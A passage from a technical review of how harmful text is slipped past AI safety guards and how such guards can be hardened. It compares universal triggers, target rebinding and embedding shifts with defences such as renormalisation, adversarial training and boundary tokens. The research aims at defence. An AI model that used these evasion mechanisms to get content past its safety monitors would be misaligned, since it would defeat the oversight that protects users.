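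The three probabilities have to come from the same attack, because a prompt that makes the model write a trigger can also change how often it complies. An uncensored version of WizardLM 7B answered 57% of the harmful prompts with no guard, but the attack got answers for 82% to 86% of them past Llama Guard. That would be impossible if compliance had stayed at 57%. Mangaokar and colleagues attribute such results to the attack prompt also making the model more likely to answer.

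An attacker has to go through the model to reach an output guard, which probably favours universal triggers over text fitted to one answer. The attacker can't easily fit text to an answer the model hasn't written yet, but a universal trigger should work on whatever the model writes.

### The 99% claim for AdvJudge-Zero

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, announced AdvJudge-Zero, a tool that finds triggers for LLM-based judges. Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers* claims a 99% success rate in bypassing controls "across several widely used architectures", a figure Infosecurity Magazine repeated. The report lists three broad categories of model but doesn't name the models or the test set, or say how many attempts the 99% is based on. It presents bypassing safety filters as a main use of the attack.

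*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), the research paper behind the tool, supports a much narrower claim. The paper tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct, mostly in mathematics, and explicitly excluded attempts to bypass safety filters. In its main test, which it calls a controlled worst case, the added text replaced the whole answer, so the judge had no wrong answer to detect. An output guard faces a different problem because the harmful content is still in the output it checks.

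In the main test, an attempt also counted as a success if any text in a large pool fooled the judge. By this measure, over 90% of attempts succeeded in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. For Llama 3.3 70B on one set of mathematics problems, the success rate was 99.85% with a pool of 936 texts, but the best single text worked only 32.7% of the time. Across nearly all the combinations, the median text worked 30.3% of the time, and a quarter of the texts worked over 63% of the time. Many of the texts would therefore meet the definition of a universal trigger for this task, but few have a success rate close to 99%.

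Li, Wu and Liu also ran a more realistic test in which the added text followed a wrong answer. The success rate was 58.1% on Omni-Judge, a specialised judge of mathematics, and 27.5% on Llama 3.2 3B. It was at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges and zero on two other specialised judges. As before, an attack counted as a success if any text in the pool worked.

Unit 42 also says that retraining can reduce the success rate from about 99% to near zero. The 99% probably comes from the paper's experiments, where two judges accepted 99.1% and 99.4% of the attacks before retraining and 0.0% and 3.7% afterwards. In those experiments, the added text again replaced the answer. Unit 42's report does not describe any separate tests on safety filters.

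Its account of access has a similar problem. Unit 42 says the tool interacts with a model "strictly as a user would", but it also describes measuring the margin between the two verdict words. Ordinary users of a deployed guard don't see that margin, so the method needs scores, either from the target or from another model.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The table lists the main results. The rate before each arrow is without an attack, and the rate after it is under attack. "Whole system" means that a language model had to write the answer.

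| Source | Guard or judge | Access | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangaokar and colleagues | Llama Guard, checking Mistral 7B | Weights or scores | 100 harmful prompts, whole system | 48% → 91–93% |
| Mangaokar and colleagues | GPT-3.5, checking Mistral 7B | None | 100 harmful prompts, whole system | 13% → 80% |
| Eiras and colleagues | WildGuard | None | 50 harmful responses | 2% → 100% |
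| Kanwat | Shieldstral 3B | Input format and verdicts | 300 flagged texts | 99.2% |
| Kanwat | Llama Guard 3 1B | Input format and verdicts | 374 flagged texts | 100% |
| Kanwat | ShieldGemma 2B | Input format and verdicts | 168 flagged texts | 100% |
| Kanwat | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Input format and verdicts | 536 flagged texts | 93.4% |
| Kanwat | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Input format and verdicts | 113 flagged texts | 100% |
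| Li, Wu and Liu | Omni-Judge (correctness) | Scores of other models | 1,200 wrong answers, any text in a pool | 58.1% |
| Unit 42 | Not named | Scores | Not given | 99% |

Mangaokar and colleagues measured whole systems, while Kanwat gave texts directly to the guard, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Without the attack, Mistral 7B answered 99 of the 100 prompts and Llama Guard let 48 of those answers through, so it caught about 51. If the attack left the model's compliance unchanged and the original 48 still got through, it released another 43 to 45 answers. The guard's bypass rate would then be roughly 84% to 88%, compared with 91% to 93% for the whole system. But the attack may have changed the model's compliance, so this estimate is uncertain.

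Kanwat measures each guard's bypass rate on the texts that guard correctly flagged, so the five rates can't be used to rank the guards. Qwen3Guard has the lowest rate, but the attack still removed about 500 of its 536 correct flags. ShieldGemma's 100% bypass rate covers far fewer flags, and because this guard is lenient, the texts it does flag may be unusually blatant.

Results can vary almost as much on a single guard. Kanwat reports four main bypass rates for Shieldstral with no added defence: 70.9%, 75.0%, 99.2% and 100%. They differ in the texts used, the score at which a text was flagged, and whether the figure describes one attack, an average over many, or the strongest of 52. Quoting only the highest would misrepresent a typical attack.

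The ranking of guards can depend on the test set. In Young's tests on 1,445 prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones, while that of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points. The tests covered only prompts, but a guard's training data could also overlap with a public set of responses.

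Studies of whole systems also need a way to decide which delivered answers are harmful. Mangaokar and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with this rule 89% and 90% of the time. Other studies use a language model as the judge, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that such judges are unreliable for measuring attacks. A trigger that fools the guard could also fool the judge, which would then count a successful attack as a failure.

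## How do attacks on embedding-based classifiers differ?

Target rebinding can't occur in an embedding-based classifier, because its input contains no task for added text to imitate. But an attacker can still change the verdict by moving the text's vector. Most encoders make this easier because they map all texts to vectors close to one common direction.

### Why text vectors crowd together

An encoder splits a text into tokens, looks up a vector for each token, and passes these vectors through layers that mix information between them. It then combines the results into one vector, for example by averaging, and usually scales that vector to length 1, so each text becomes a point on a sphere in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the encoder's representations of the two texts are. It is 1 when the vectors point in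 the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Text encoders use only part of the sphere of possible directions. If they used all of it, the vectors of two randomly chosen texts would be almost at right angles, because random directions in 768 dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports average similarities between Wikipedia texts of 0.36 to 0.81 across five encoders. The average was 0.71 for sentence-t5-base, a small public encoder used in the paper's main attack.

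The similarity comes from a component that all the vectors share. Let μ be the mean of the vectors of many texts. If the vectors pointed in all directions, they would cancel out and μ would be close to zero. The average of e·e′ over all pairs of texts is μ·μ, the squared length of μ, so an average similarity of 0.71 implies a length of √0.71, or about 0.84. The average cosine between a text's vector and μ is also 0.84, which corresponds to an angle of about 33°.

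Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured the length of μ directly in 38 encoders from 15 organisations. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.85 in the five encoders they studied in most detail. In one of these, nomic-v1, it was 0.59, close to the 0.60 implied by the earlier measurement of 0.36. The mean vector hardly changed with the language of the text, so it seems to be a property of the encoder and not of the texts sampled. The 38 encoders can't be used to estimate how common long mean vectors are, because the researchers added models with long ones after noticing that these benefited most from a correction.

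The cause of the crowding is uncertain. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes it to self-attention, the mechanism that mixes information between tokens, but they didn't trace the mean vector to any part of an encoder.

### What a shift does to the score

Any unit vector e can be written in terms of its angle φ to the mean direction:

**e = cos φ · m + sin φ · u**

Here m is the mean vector scaled to length 1, and u is a unit vector at right angles to it. All texts share m, so most of what distinguishes one text from another is in u. Putting this into a linear classifier's margin, w·e + b, gives

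**margin = cos φ · (w·m) + sin φ · (w·u) + b**

The evidence of harm is mostly in w·u. A trigger can move the text towards the mean direction, which reduces the angle φ and gives that evidence less weight. On sentence-t5-base, the strongest trigger of this kind raised a text's average similarity to other texts from 0.71 to 0.79. Dividing 0.79 by 0.84 gives an average cosine of 0.94 with the mean direction, so φ typically falls from about 33° to 20°. This reduces sin φ from 0.54 to 0.35, so the classifier loses about a third of its evidence even if u doesn't change.

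A trigger can also change u, which moves the text away from others with the same meaning. Liang and colleagues measured this by comparing Wikipedia entries with simplified versions. One trigger lowered the average similarity between an entry and its simplified version from 0.96 to 0.89 on sentence-t5-base. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, a general language model that they turned into an encoder by averaging its token vectors, the similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.34. The model's average for texts on different subjects was 0.81.

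Both kinds of trigger can move a text's embedding outside the narrow band that ordinary texts occupy. The classifier learns to separate examples inside this band, and the training data does not constrain its scores elsewhere. Liang and colleagues say this is why the attack works.

One of their results suggests that leaving the band isn't the only reason AUROC falls. They also tried triggers that push texts away from the mean direction, towards the opposite end of the sphere. These should take texts out of the band too, but AUROC didn't fall, and in some cases it rose. The push was weaker, at 1 standard deviation compared with 2.5 for the strongest push towards the mean, so these texts may not have left the band. Another possible explanation is that moving away from the mean increases sin φ, which gives the evidence of harm more weight in the formula for the margin.

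The text's reduced weight in the embedding can't explain the whole effect either. If w·u is positive for a harmful text and negative for a harmless one, shrinking either value toward zero doesn't reverse their order. A trigger that brings AUROC close to chance probably changes u as well.

### The magic-words study

Liang and colleagues call their universal triggers "magic words". They built guards by using sentence-t5-base to turn texts into vectors and training three classifiers on the vectors:

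- logistic regression, which is the weighted sum described earlier
- a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between harmful and harmless examples
- a neural network with two hidden layers

The researchers trained the three classifiers on data from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and used each as both an input guard and an output guard. They then added one trigger that moves texts towards the mean and one that moves them away from their original meaning. AUROC fell sharply for all three classifiers, on both inputs and outputs, and the paper describes their performance as close to random guessing.

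The same triggers worked on all three, so the weakness seems to lie mainly in the encoder. Replacing a linear classifier with a neural network doesn't help much if the vector no longer contains usable evidence of harm, or contains it in a form that was absent from the network's training data.

The paper gives exact figures for guards built on two much larger encoders, e5-mistral-7b-instruct and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. This table shows AUROC without a trigger and with the strongest one for each row:

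| Guard | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-mistral, inputs | 0.95 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.65 | 0.97 → 0.70 |
| e5-mistral, outputs | 0.94 → 0.67 | 0.96 → 0.73 | 0.95 → 0.68 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral, outputs | 0.97 → 0.67 | 0.95 → 0.76 | 0.97 → 0.67 |

All the triggers in the table were developed on sentence-t5-base, so the attack transferred from a small encoder to much larger ones. Against the output guards built on SFR-Embedding-Mistral, triggers developed on that encoder did no better. But the table shows the best triggers, picked after the results were known. Of nine triggers tried on e5-mistral, the weakest left AUROC on outputs at 0.87 or above.

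AUROC can't be converted to a bypass rate without further assumptions. As a rough guide, suppose that harmful and harmless scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, that the threshold is set halfway between their means before the attack, and that the attack lowers only the harmful scores. A fall in AUROC from 0.94 to 0.67 would then raise the miss rate from about 14% to 68%. That would be a serious failure, but less severe than the near-total failure Kanwat found with the strongest attacks on LLM-based guards.

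The small training set is a more important limitation, because a classifier trained on few requests and answers has little basis for scoring unusual vectors. An embedding-based classifier trained on as many examples as Llama Guard was might resist these triggers better, but the study doesn't test this.

Liang and colleagues also show conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and the Chinese chatbot SparkDesk in which a request failed at first but succeeded once they added a trigger to the prompt or asked for one in the answer. These examples show that chatbots will sometimes write a trigger when asked, which an attack on an output guard requires. They are weak evidence about embedding-based classifiers, because the companies don't say which guards they use, and a changed prompt may also make the language model itself more willing to answer.

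### Renormalisation

The defence that Liang and colleagues propose removes the shared component. The developer estimates μ from a large sample of ordinary text, subtracts it from every vector, and scales the result back to length 1:

**e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖**

The double bars denote length. The small classifier must be trained on the new vectors, and the guard must apply the same steps to every text it checks. The encoder does not change.

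A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose harmful texts lie 30° to one side of the mean direction and harmless texts 30° to the other. Their vectors are (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), and the mean is (0.87, 0). Only the second coordinate separates them, so let the guard flag a text when that coordinate is at least half its usual value for harmful texts. This makes the boundary 0.25 before renormalisation and 0.5 afterwards. One trigger moves a harmful text to 10° from the mean direction, and a stronger one moves it to 3°:

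| Text | Original vector | Verdict | Renormalised vector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0.87, −0.50) | Cleared | (0, −1) | Cleared |
| Harmful | (0.87, 0.50) | Flagged | (0, 1) | Flagged |
| Harmful, with trigger | (0.98, 0.17) | Cleared | (0.56, 0.83) | Flagged |
| Harmful, with stronger trigger | (1.00, 0.05) | Cleared | (0.93, 0.37) | Cleared |

In the third row, subtracting the mean leaves (0.12, 0.17), whose length is 0.21. Dividing by that length restores most of the second coordinate, and the guard flags the text again. The stronger trigger leaves so little of the second coordinate that the same steps can't recover enough of it for the guard to flag the text.

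On sentence-t5-base, Liang and colleagues found that renormalisation recovered much of the lost AUROC on both input and output guards. The recovery was only partial, and they tested it on one encoder against triggers chosen before the defence was in place, so the results don't support their claim that the method "can eradicate the security risk". An attacker who knows about the defence could look for triggers that work on the renormalised vectors.

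Standardisation, a similar correction, gave no significant protection in the same test and sometimes lowered AUROC further. It also subtracts the mean, but then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across ordinary texts. Ordinary texts vary very little along the mean direction, so the division magnifies the movement that the trigger causes. In the example, suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the second 0.5. The weaker trigger's vector becomes roughly (5.9, 0.35). The second coordinate is below the boundary of 0.5, and the first is nearly six standard deviations from the mean, well outside the classifier's training data.

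Ren and colleagues studied a variant of renormalisation that removes the part of each vector along the mean direction entirely, instead of subtracting the same μ from every text:

**e″ = (e − (e·m)m) / ‖e − (e·m)m‖**

In the two-dimensional example, this turns both attacked texts back into (0, 1), because a shift towards the mean no longer affects the result. A real trigger would also change u, and the formula can't undo that. The variant is also less sensitive to errors in the estimated mean, since an error in the length of μ doesn't affect it.

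They tested no attacks, only whether these corrections help or harm ordinary tasks such as search and classification. The table gives the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points, for the five encoders that they studied in detail:

| Encoder | Length of μ | Subtract the mean | Remove the mean direction | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
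| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

Full whitening, which goes further than standardisation by making the vectors vary equally in every direction, lowered the score of every encoder. The two milder corrections had small effects, nearly all positive. Across the 38 encoders, removing the mean direction clearly improved classification in 29 and clearly harmed it in none, though it clearly harmed search in four. A developer can therefore usually add either of the milder corrections with little loss of accuracy, though the security benefit may turn out to be modest. The scaling step matters, because subtracting the mean without scaling back to unit length made almost no difference to the scores.

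Liang and colleagues suggest two further repairs, based on a theory about where these triggers come from. Training rarely updates the vectors of rare tokens, so a few may remain by chance in positions that strongly affect the encoder's output. Developers could remove rare tokens from the vocabulary or reset their vectors to an average value. The theory may explain some triggers, but several effective ones are ordinary English words that an encoder needs.

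None of these repairs addresses changes to the harmful text itself. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) used character changes and word substitutions against six detectors that check prompts, most of them built on small encoders. These attacks evaded detection in up to 100% of cases.

### Direct comparisons of guard designs

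The clearest comparison of the two designs would be to train an LLM-based guard and an embedding-based classifier on the same data and attack both with the same triggers. Li and colleagues come closest. They gave eight existing systems the same added text and the same 100 cases per condition, but they tested inputs, and the systems differ in training as well as design. Prompt Guard 2 is the most like an embedding-based classifier. It is a small encoder with a classification step on top, available with 86 million or 22 million parameters. None of the eight pairs a general-purpose encoder with a separately trained classifier, as the magic-words study did.

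The statement that got most phishing emails past Llama Guard 3 raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate for hidden instructions from 66% to 100%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because Llama Guard was judging emails and Prompt Guard was judging the results of tool calls. Llama Guard had also flagged only 52 of the 100 phishing emails before the attack, so its 62% miss rate under attack represents about 32 emails. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training, saying that a model trained to detect injected instructions treats a comment about the input as a sign of an attack.

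Some systems did perform the same task, detecting hidden instructions, without an attack. Llama Guard 3 caught 30% of them and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless cases. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 64% and wrongly flagged 5% after the researchers lowered its threshold. At the usual 0.5, it would have caught none. Jev and the five general-purpose language models, which all received the question along with the text, caught 95% to 98% with no false alarms. Llama Guard's categories don't cover hidden instructions, so its low score partly reflects the choice of task, but the result still shows an advantage of guards that accept a question.

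When the researchers sent the same unmodified input again, the general-purpose models in the study changed their decision in 1.5% to 8.6% of cases, depending on the model and task. Llama Guard 3 never changed its decision on the emails. An attack that appears to get 5% of texts past a general-purpose model may therefore have no effect, whereas the same 5% would be a real effect on a guard that always gives the same verdict for the same input.

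### What can be inferred across studies

The other differences come from separate studies with different texts, guards and measures, so the following comparison is tentative:

| | LLM-based guard | Embedding-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of error | Irrelevant features, harmless surroundings, target rebinding | A shift that hides the evidence of harm or takes the vector outside the training data |
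| Access needed | Ranges from none to full weights; the input format is often enough | The encoder's vectors or weights, or those of another encoder |
| Transfer | Triggers from other models worked on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro | Triggers from a small encoder worked on two much larger ones |
| Running cost | Higher for large models and for those that reason in writing | Often lower, but depends on the encoder |
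| Repairs | Further training, changes to the guard's input | Renormalisation, retraining the small classifier or the encoder |

The causes overlap more than the table suggests. Both designs can learn irrelevant features from their training data, and harmless text around a harmful passage should affect both. If an encoder averages its token vectors, a harmful passage that makes up a tenth of the text contributes only about a tenth of the average, so adding enough harmless text should weaken the evidence, whatever the words. An LLM-based guard can in principle pick out the harmful passage, but WildGuard failed to when Eiras and colleagues surrounded it with harmless text. By contrast, Li and colleagues added up to 16,000 tokens of harmless text to harmful requests and got at most 5% of them past Jev and the general-purpose models. Neither study reports an equivalent test of an embedding-based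 classifier.

The most important practical difference may be how much access the attacker needs. Attacking an embedding-based classifier requires only the encoder, and many developers use a public one. The attacker doesn't need the small classifier, its training data or its scores. Fine-tuning the encoder privately would change its geometry and might block some triggers, but the transfer results suggest that keeping the encoder secret isn't a reliable defence. The same is true of keeping an LLM-based guard secret.

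Hiding a guard's scores may not help much either. Li and colleagues ran an automated attack on 50 blocked requests, first with the judge's probabilities and then with only its decisions. Against Jev, the attack succeeded on 5 requests with the probabilities and 4 without them. Against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the five general-purpose models, it succeeded on 11 with them and 14 without. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but successful attacks needed fewer attempts when they had the probabilities. An attacker who can study an embedding-based classifier's encoder offline should depend even less on the classifier's scores.

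Embedding-based classifiers may be easier to fool with altered text, but the two studies compared here don't show how much of the gap is due to their design. Hackett and colleagues found that Nvidia's NeMo Guard, which combines pre-trained embeddings with a small classifier, missed an average of 72.5% of jailbreak prompts with altered characters. Li and colleagues got only 8% to 14% of flagged requests past Jev and the general-purpose models by translating them into Chinese. These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies altered the text in different ways and counted different prompts. The first figure covers 78 prompts, including any that NeMo Guard would have missed without the alterations, while the second counts only requests that the judge had flagged.

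Embedding-based classifiers are usually favoured because they cost less to run. Liang and colleagues say that checking outputs with a second language model doubles the cost and that text classifiers are cheaper, but they report no measurements. Li and colleagues measured a median of 0.7 seconds per decision for Jev and 4 to 24 seconds for the general-purpose models, but gave no times for Llama Guard or Prompt Guard. Much of the saving probably comes from using a smaller model. A 7-billion-parameter encoder, like one in the magic-words study, may well cost more to run than the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The saving is clearest when an application already computes text vectors for another purpose, such as search, because the small classifier then adds almost nothing to the cost.

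Embedding-based classifiers are also easier to repair. Retraining the small classifier is quick, and renormalisation needs only an average over ordinary text. Renormalisation has no obvious counterpart for target rebinding, where the guard's error depends on how it interprets the input rather than on a fixed direction that a developer could remove. Developers can train either kind of guard on texts that contain triggers, but for an embedding-based classifier this may require changing the encoder too. If a trigger gives a harmful text and a harmless one nearly the same vector, no classifier that receives only the vector can tell them apart.

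## Can a guard be trained to resist triggers?

Training can make a guard resist nearly all triggers of the kinds it was trained on, and many closely related ones. In one guard, training cut the bypass rate from 75% to about 1%, although an attacker who knows the defence and can see the guard's scores can still get past it. The training target matters a great deal, because some targets stop the attack but leave the guard unable to detect harm elsewhere in the text.

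### What the training examples contain

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attacked examples to a model's training data. For a guard, the developer takes a harmful text, adds a trigger and keeps the label "unsafe", because the harmful content remains. Training then penalises the guard whenever the trigger lowers its score, which pushes it to rely on features that the trigger doesn't change.

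A guard trained only on these examples would learn to treat an unusual layout as a sign of harm, because many triggers have labels and nested sections, and every training text with that layout would be harmful. It would then flag forms, chat logs and lists of frequently asked questions. The training set therefore also needs harmless texts with triggers added, and ordinary harmless texts with an unusual structure. Unaltered texts help keep the guard's everyday verdicts stable.

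Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, measured what happens without the harmless examples. They trained a guard for prompts, starting from Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless prompts that an automated attacker had disguised. Disguises aren't triggers, but the risk of learning the wrong lesson is the same. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the guard cleared:

| Training data | Everyday questions | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
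|---|---|---|
| Full set | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No disguised harmless prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts at all | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The two reduced training sets also made the guard flag more of the harmful prompts, so a developer who measured only the miss rate would have concluded that the guard had improved.

The developer also has to decide when to generate the attacks. A fixed collection is simpler, but Qi and colleagues had the attacker produce new disguises against the latest version of the guard throughout training. Their guard flagged an average of 95.0% of the harmful prompts in nine public datasets, compared with 89.6% for a guard trained on the same number of examples from a fixed collection. On kinds of attack kept out of training, the attacker's success rate fell from 54% against an early version of the guard to 26% against the final one.

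A guard can also be trained without human labels. *Guarding the Meaning* describes a method that uses a language model to rephrase a response in several ways, discards versions that change the meaning, and trains the guard to score the rest consistently. A guard trained this way can still be consistently wrong. Triggers also add text instead of rephrasing it, so training against them needs a different rule for what the score should be.

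### Segment-max self-distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before training. Kanwat designed a version of this method, called segment-max self-distillation, to prevent target rebinding. It has five steps:

1. The developer makes a frozen copy of the guard.
2. The developer builds a training text from known segments. In an attacked example, these are the original text and the passage that the attacker wants the guard to grade instead.
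3. The frozen copy scores the whole text, and then scores each segment on its own.
4. The highest of these scores becomes the target.
5. The student reads only the whole text, and training adjusts its weights to bring its score closer to the target.

For a text c with segments s₁ to sₙ, and with f₀ as the frozen copy's score, the target is

**target(c) = max( f₀(c), f₀(s₁), …, f₀(sₙ) )**

Suppose a harmful request scores 0.95 on its own and a harmless passage scores 0.02. The attacker combines them with an imitation of the grading task, and the frozen copy scores the whole text at only 0.03. The student's target is max(0.03, 0.95, 0.02) = 0.95. The student starts out identical to the frozen copy, so it also scores the whole text at 0.03, and training has to raise its margin from −3.5 to 2.9.

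Training does this by reducing the cross-entropy between the student's score q and the target y:

**loss = −[ y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q) ]**

In the example, the loss starts at 3.33. Its slope with respect to the student's margin is q − y, or −0.92, so raising the margin reduces the loss. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.20 when q equals 0.95, where the slope is zero. Training therefore restores the score that the request had without the trigger, but no higher.

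The formula includes the score of the whole text because two passages can be harmless separately but harmful together. If they score 0.10 and 0.15 alone but 0.80 together, the target is 0.80. If the frozen copy of the original guard doesn't recognise the combined harm, the student won't learn to recognise it either.

An ordinary text with no trigger has no separate segments, so its target is its original score. The student therefore learns to reproduce the old guard's verdicts on ordinary texts, including the wrong ones. The method doesn't need to know which segment came from the attacker, because the maximum is taken over all segments. It uses the segments only during training, unlike defences that split and score every text at run time.

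### Results on Shieldstral

Kanwat trained Shieldstral on 16,250 examples. Of these, 15,000 came from 5,000 texts, each included once unaltered and twice in altered versions, nearly all of which were attacks. The other 1,250 were harmless texts with unusual structure, which he made by filling nine layouts with ordinary material. He trained a small set of additional weights and left the original ones fixed. A run took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

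Kanwat's main test used families of attack that he had excluded from training, and new passages and questions in the imitation tasks. Before training, these attacks got 75.0% of flagged texts past the guard. The rate fell to 0.8% and 1.6% in two training runs with different random seeds. Kanwat later retrained the guard with newer software, using the same recipe and the first run's seed, and measured 0.95%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one lucky run.

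The test attacks were excluded from training, but all of them placed the imitation task after the harmful text, as did about 95% of the attacked training examples. The results therefore show that the guard can handle new wording and new label styles in a familiar position, but not how it handles text added elsewhere.

On 1,500 ordinary texts, training changed the guard's AUROC from 0.81 to about 0.80, its false-positive rate from 5.9% to between 5.2% and 5.3%, and its recall (the share of harmful texts it flags) from 47.1% to between 46.4% and 46.7%. Before training, an attack that removes three quarters of the guard's correct flags would leave it catching about 12% of harmful texts. After training, it would catch about 46% under attack. The training almost removes the effect of these triggers, but the guard still misses more than half of harmful texts even without an attack.

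The small drop in AUROC doesn't prove that training is harmless. Before the test, Kanwat set non-inferiority margins, the largest losses he would accept, of 0.01 for AUROC and 2 percentage points for recall. To pass, the whole 95% interval for each change had to stay within its margin. He tested a version of the trained guard that also uses boundary tokens. Its AUROC changed by −0.010, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.021, and its recall changed by −0.1 points, with an interval from −5.0 to +4.8. Both intervals include losses well beyond the margins, so the study did not establish non-inferiority.

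Comparing the two guards' scores text by text might settle the question without many more texts. Kanwat calculated the intervals as if the guards had scored separate samples, although both scored the same 1,500 texts. A text-by-text comparison would probably give narrower intervals, because the two guards' scores should be closely related. His published results don't include the individual scores needed to do this.

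The false-positive rate on harmless texts with unusual structure fell from 5.8% to 5.0%. The test used the same nine layouts as the training data, filled with new text, so the guard might do worse on unfamiliar layouts. On harmless prompts that guards tend to flag, the false-positive rate rose from 51.5% to 52.0% in one run and to 54.3% in the other.

### Boundary tokens

A different approach is to mark the beginning and end of the text under review with boundary tokens, which are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary that no typed text can produce. Only the application can insert them, so an attacker can't forge the end of the text. With ordinary labels, an attacker could do this by typing the same labels into the text.

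The idea comes from defences against prompt injection, in which text supplied as data contains instructions that a language model then follows. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a flaw in early telephone networks, which sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller could get free calls by playing the right tone. Telephone companies fixed this by separating the two channels, and StruQ is designed to separate instructions from data in the same way. The application puts reserved tokens between them and deletes any imitation of those tokens from the data.

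StruQ also trains the model to use the separation. At least half of the training examples are ordinary. In the rest, the data contains an extra instruction that the correct output ignores. On two models with 7 billion parameters, StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack from as much as 96% to 2% or less. Attacks that a computer had optimised against the model were harder to stop. The strongest still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other, down from 97% and 99%.

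Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that training on correct answers alone isn't enough for a model that writes free text. Such a model has countless possible answers, so making the correct one more likely doesn't necessarily make the one the attacker wants unlikely. SecAlign therefore shows the model a correct and an incorrect answer to each attacked input and trains it to prefer the correct one. This brought the success rate of most optimised attacks below 10%.

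A guard needs the second answer less. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier has few possible outputs, so encouraging the right one is nearly the same as discouraging the wrong one. If a guard's score compares only "safe" and "unsafe", encouraging one is exactly the same as discouraging the other, because raising the share of one lowers the share of the other.

Kanwat adapted reserved tokens to Shieldstral by placing one before and one after the text under review. He converted the text to tokens separately, with a setting that turns any imitation of a control token into ordinary characters, without deleting anything. Without further training, the boundary tokens had no benefit. The bypass rate was 76.8% with them and 75.0% without them.

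This is what one would expect from tokens that the model never saw in its original training. An attacker couldn't forge them, but nothing in that training had taught the guard to treat them as a boundary. StruQ had a related problem, because its fine-tuning was too short to teach the model a new token from scratch. It therefore initialized each reserved token with the vector of a similar ordinary word.

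When Kanwat combined the boundary with segment-max training, the bypass rate was 0.9%, within the range of the two runs without a boundary. On texts that all three trained guards had originally flagged, the boundary's advantage was 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to +1.5. So training accounts for nearly all the improvement in this test, although the boundary helped against an adaptive attack.

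A developer who adds boundary tokens to another guard must also check that typed text can't produce them. After changing the setting, Kanwat found no reserved token that ordinary text could produce on Shieldstral or Llama Guard 3 1B. On ShieldGemma 2B, text could still produce 242 of the 249 tokens he checked.

### How the training target affects the result

Kanwat compared segment-max with two other training targets. The simpler one is the hard label from the original dataset, which is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones. The other is a clean-copy target, where the frozen guard scores the text without the attacker's addition and the student has to match that score on the attacked version.

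The idea of training a model against a frozen copy of itself that sees clean input comes from work on AI agents. In *SecOPD* (2026), the model answers an attacked input, and the frozen copy, which sees the clean version, rates each token of the answer. *RAISED* (2026) trains an agent to match the predictions its frozen copy made before malicious instructions were added to its tool results. Both methods teach a model to act as though the injected instruction were absent.

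That is the right lesson for an agent, which should carry on with the user's task, but not for a guard, because the added passage may itself be harmful and the application will deliver it with the rest of the text. The table gives the target for three invented texts, with each part's own score in brackets. The targets are based on the assumption that the hard label describes only the original text, which fits the results below.

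| Original text | Added passage | Segment-max | Clean copy | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (0.95) | Harmless (0.02) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Harmful, but the guard misses it (0.30) | Harmless (0.02) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Harmless (0.02) | Harmful (0.95) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 |

The second row shows the advantage of hard labels, which correct the guard's existing mistakes. The third row shows a serious problem with both alternatives, which reward the guard for clearing a text that contains obvious harm when the harm follows an imitation task.

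Shieldstral learned this mistake from both:

| Training target | Bypass rate | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged when the harm comes after the imitation task begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.81 | 47.1% | 5.9% | 100% |
| Segment-max | 0.8–1.6% | 0.80 | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 100% |
| Clean copy | 2.1% | 0.82 | 47.4% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Hard labels | 0.9–1.1% | 0.92–0.93 | 83.3–84.6% | 12.6–14.9% | 8.0–8.6% |

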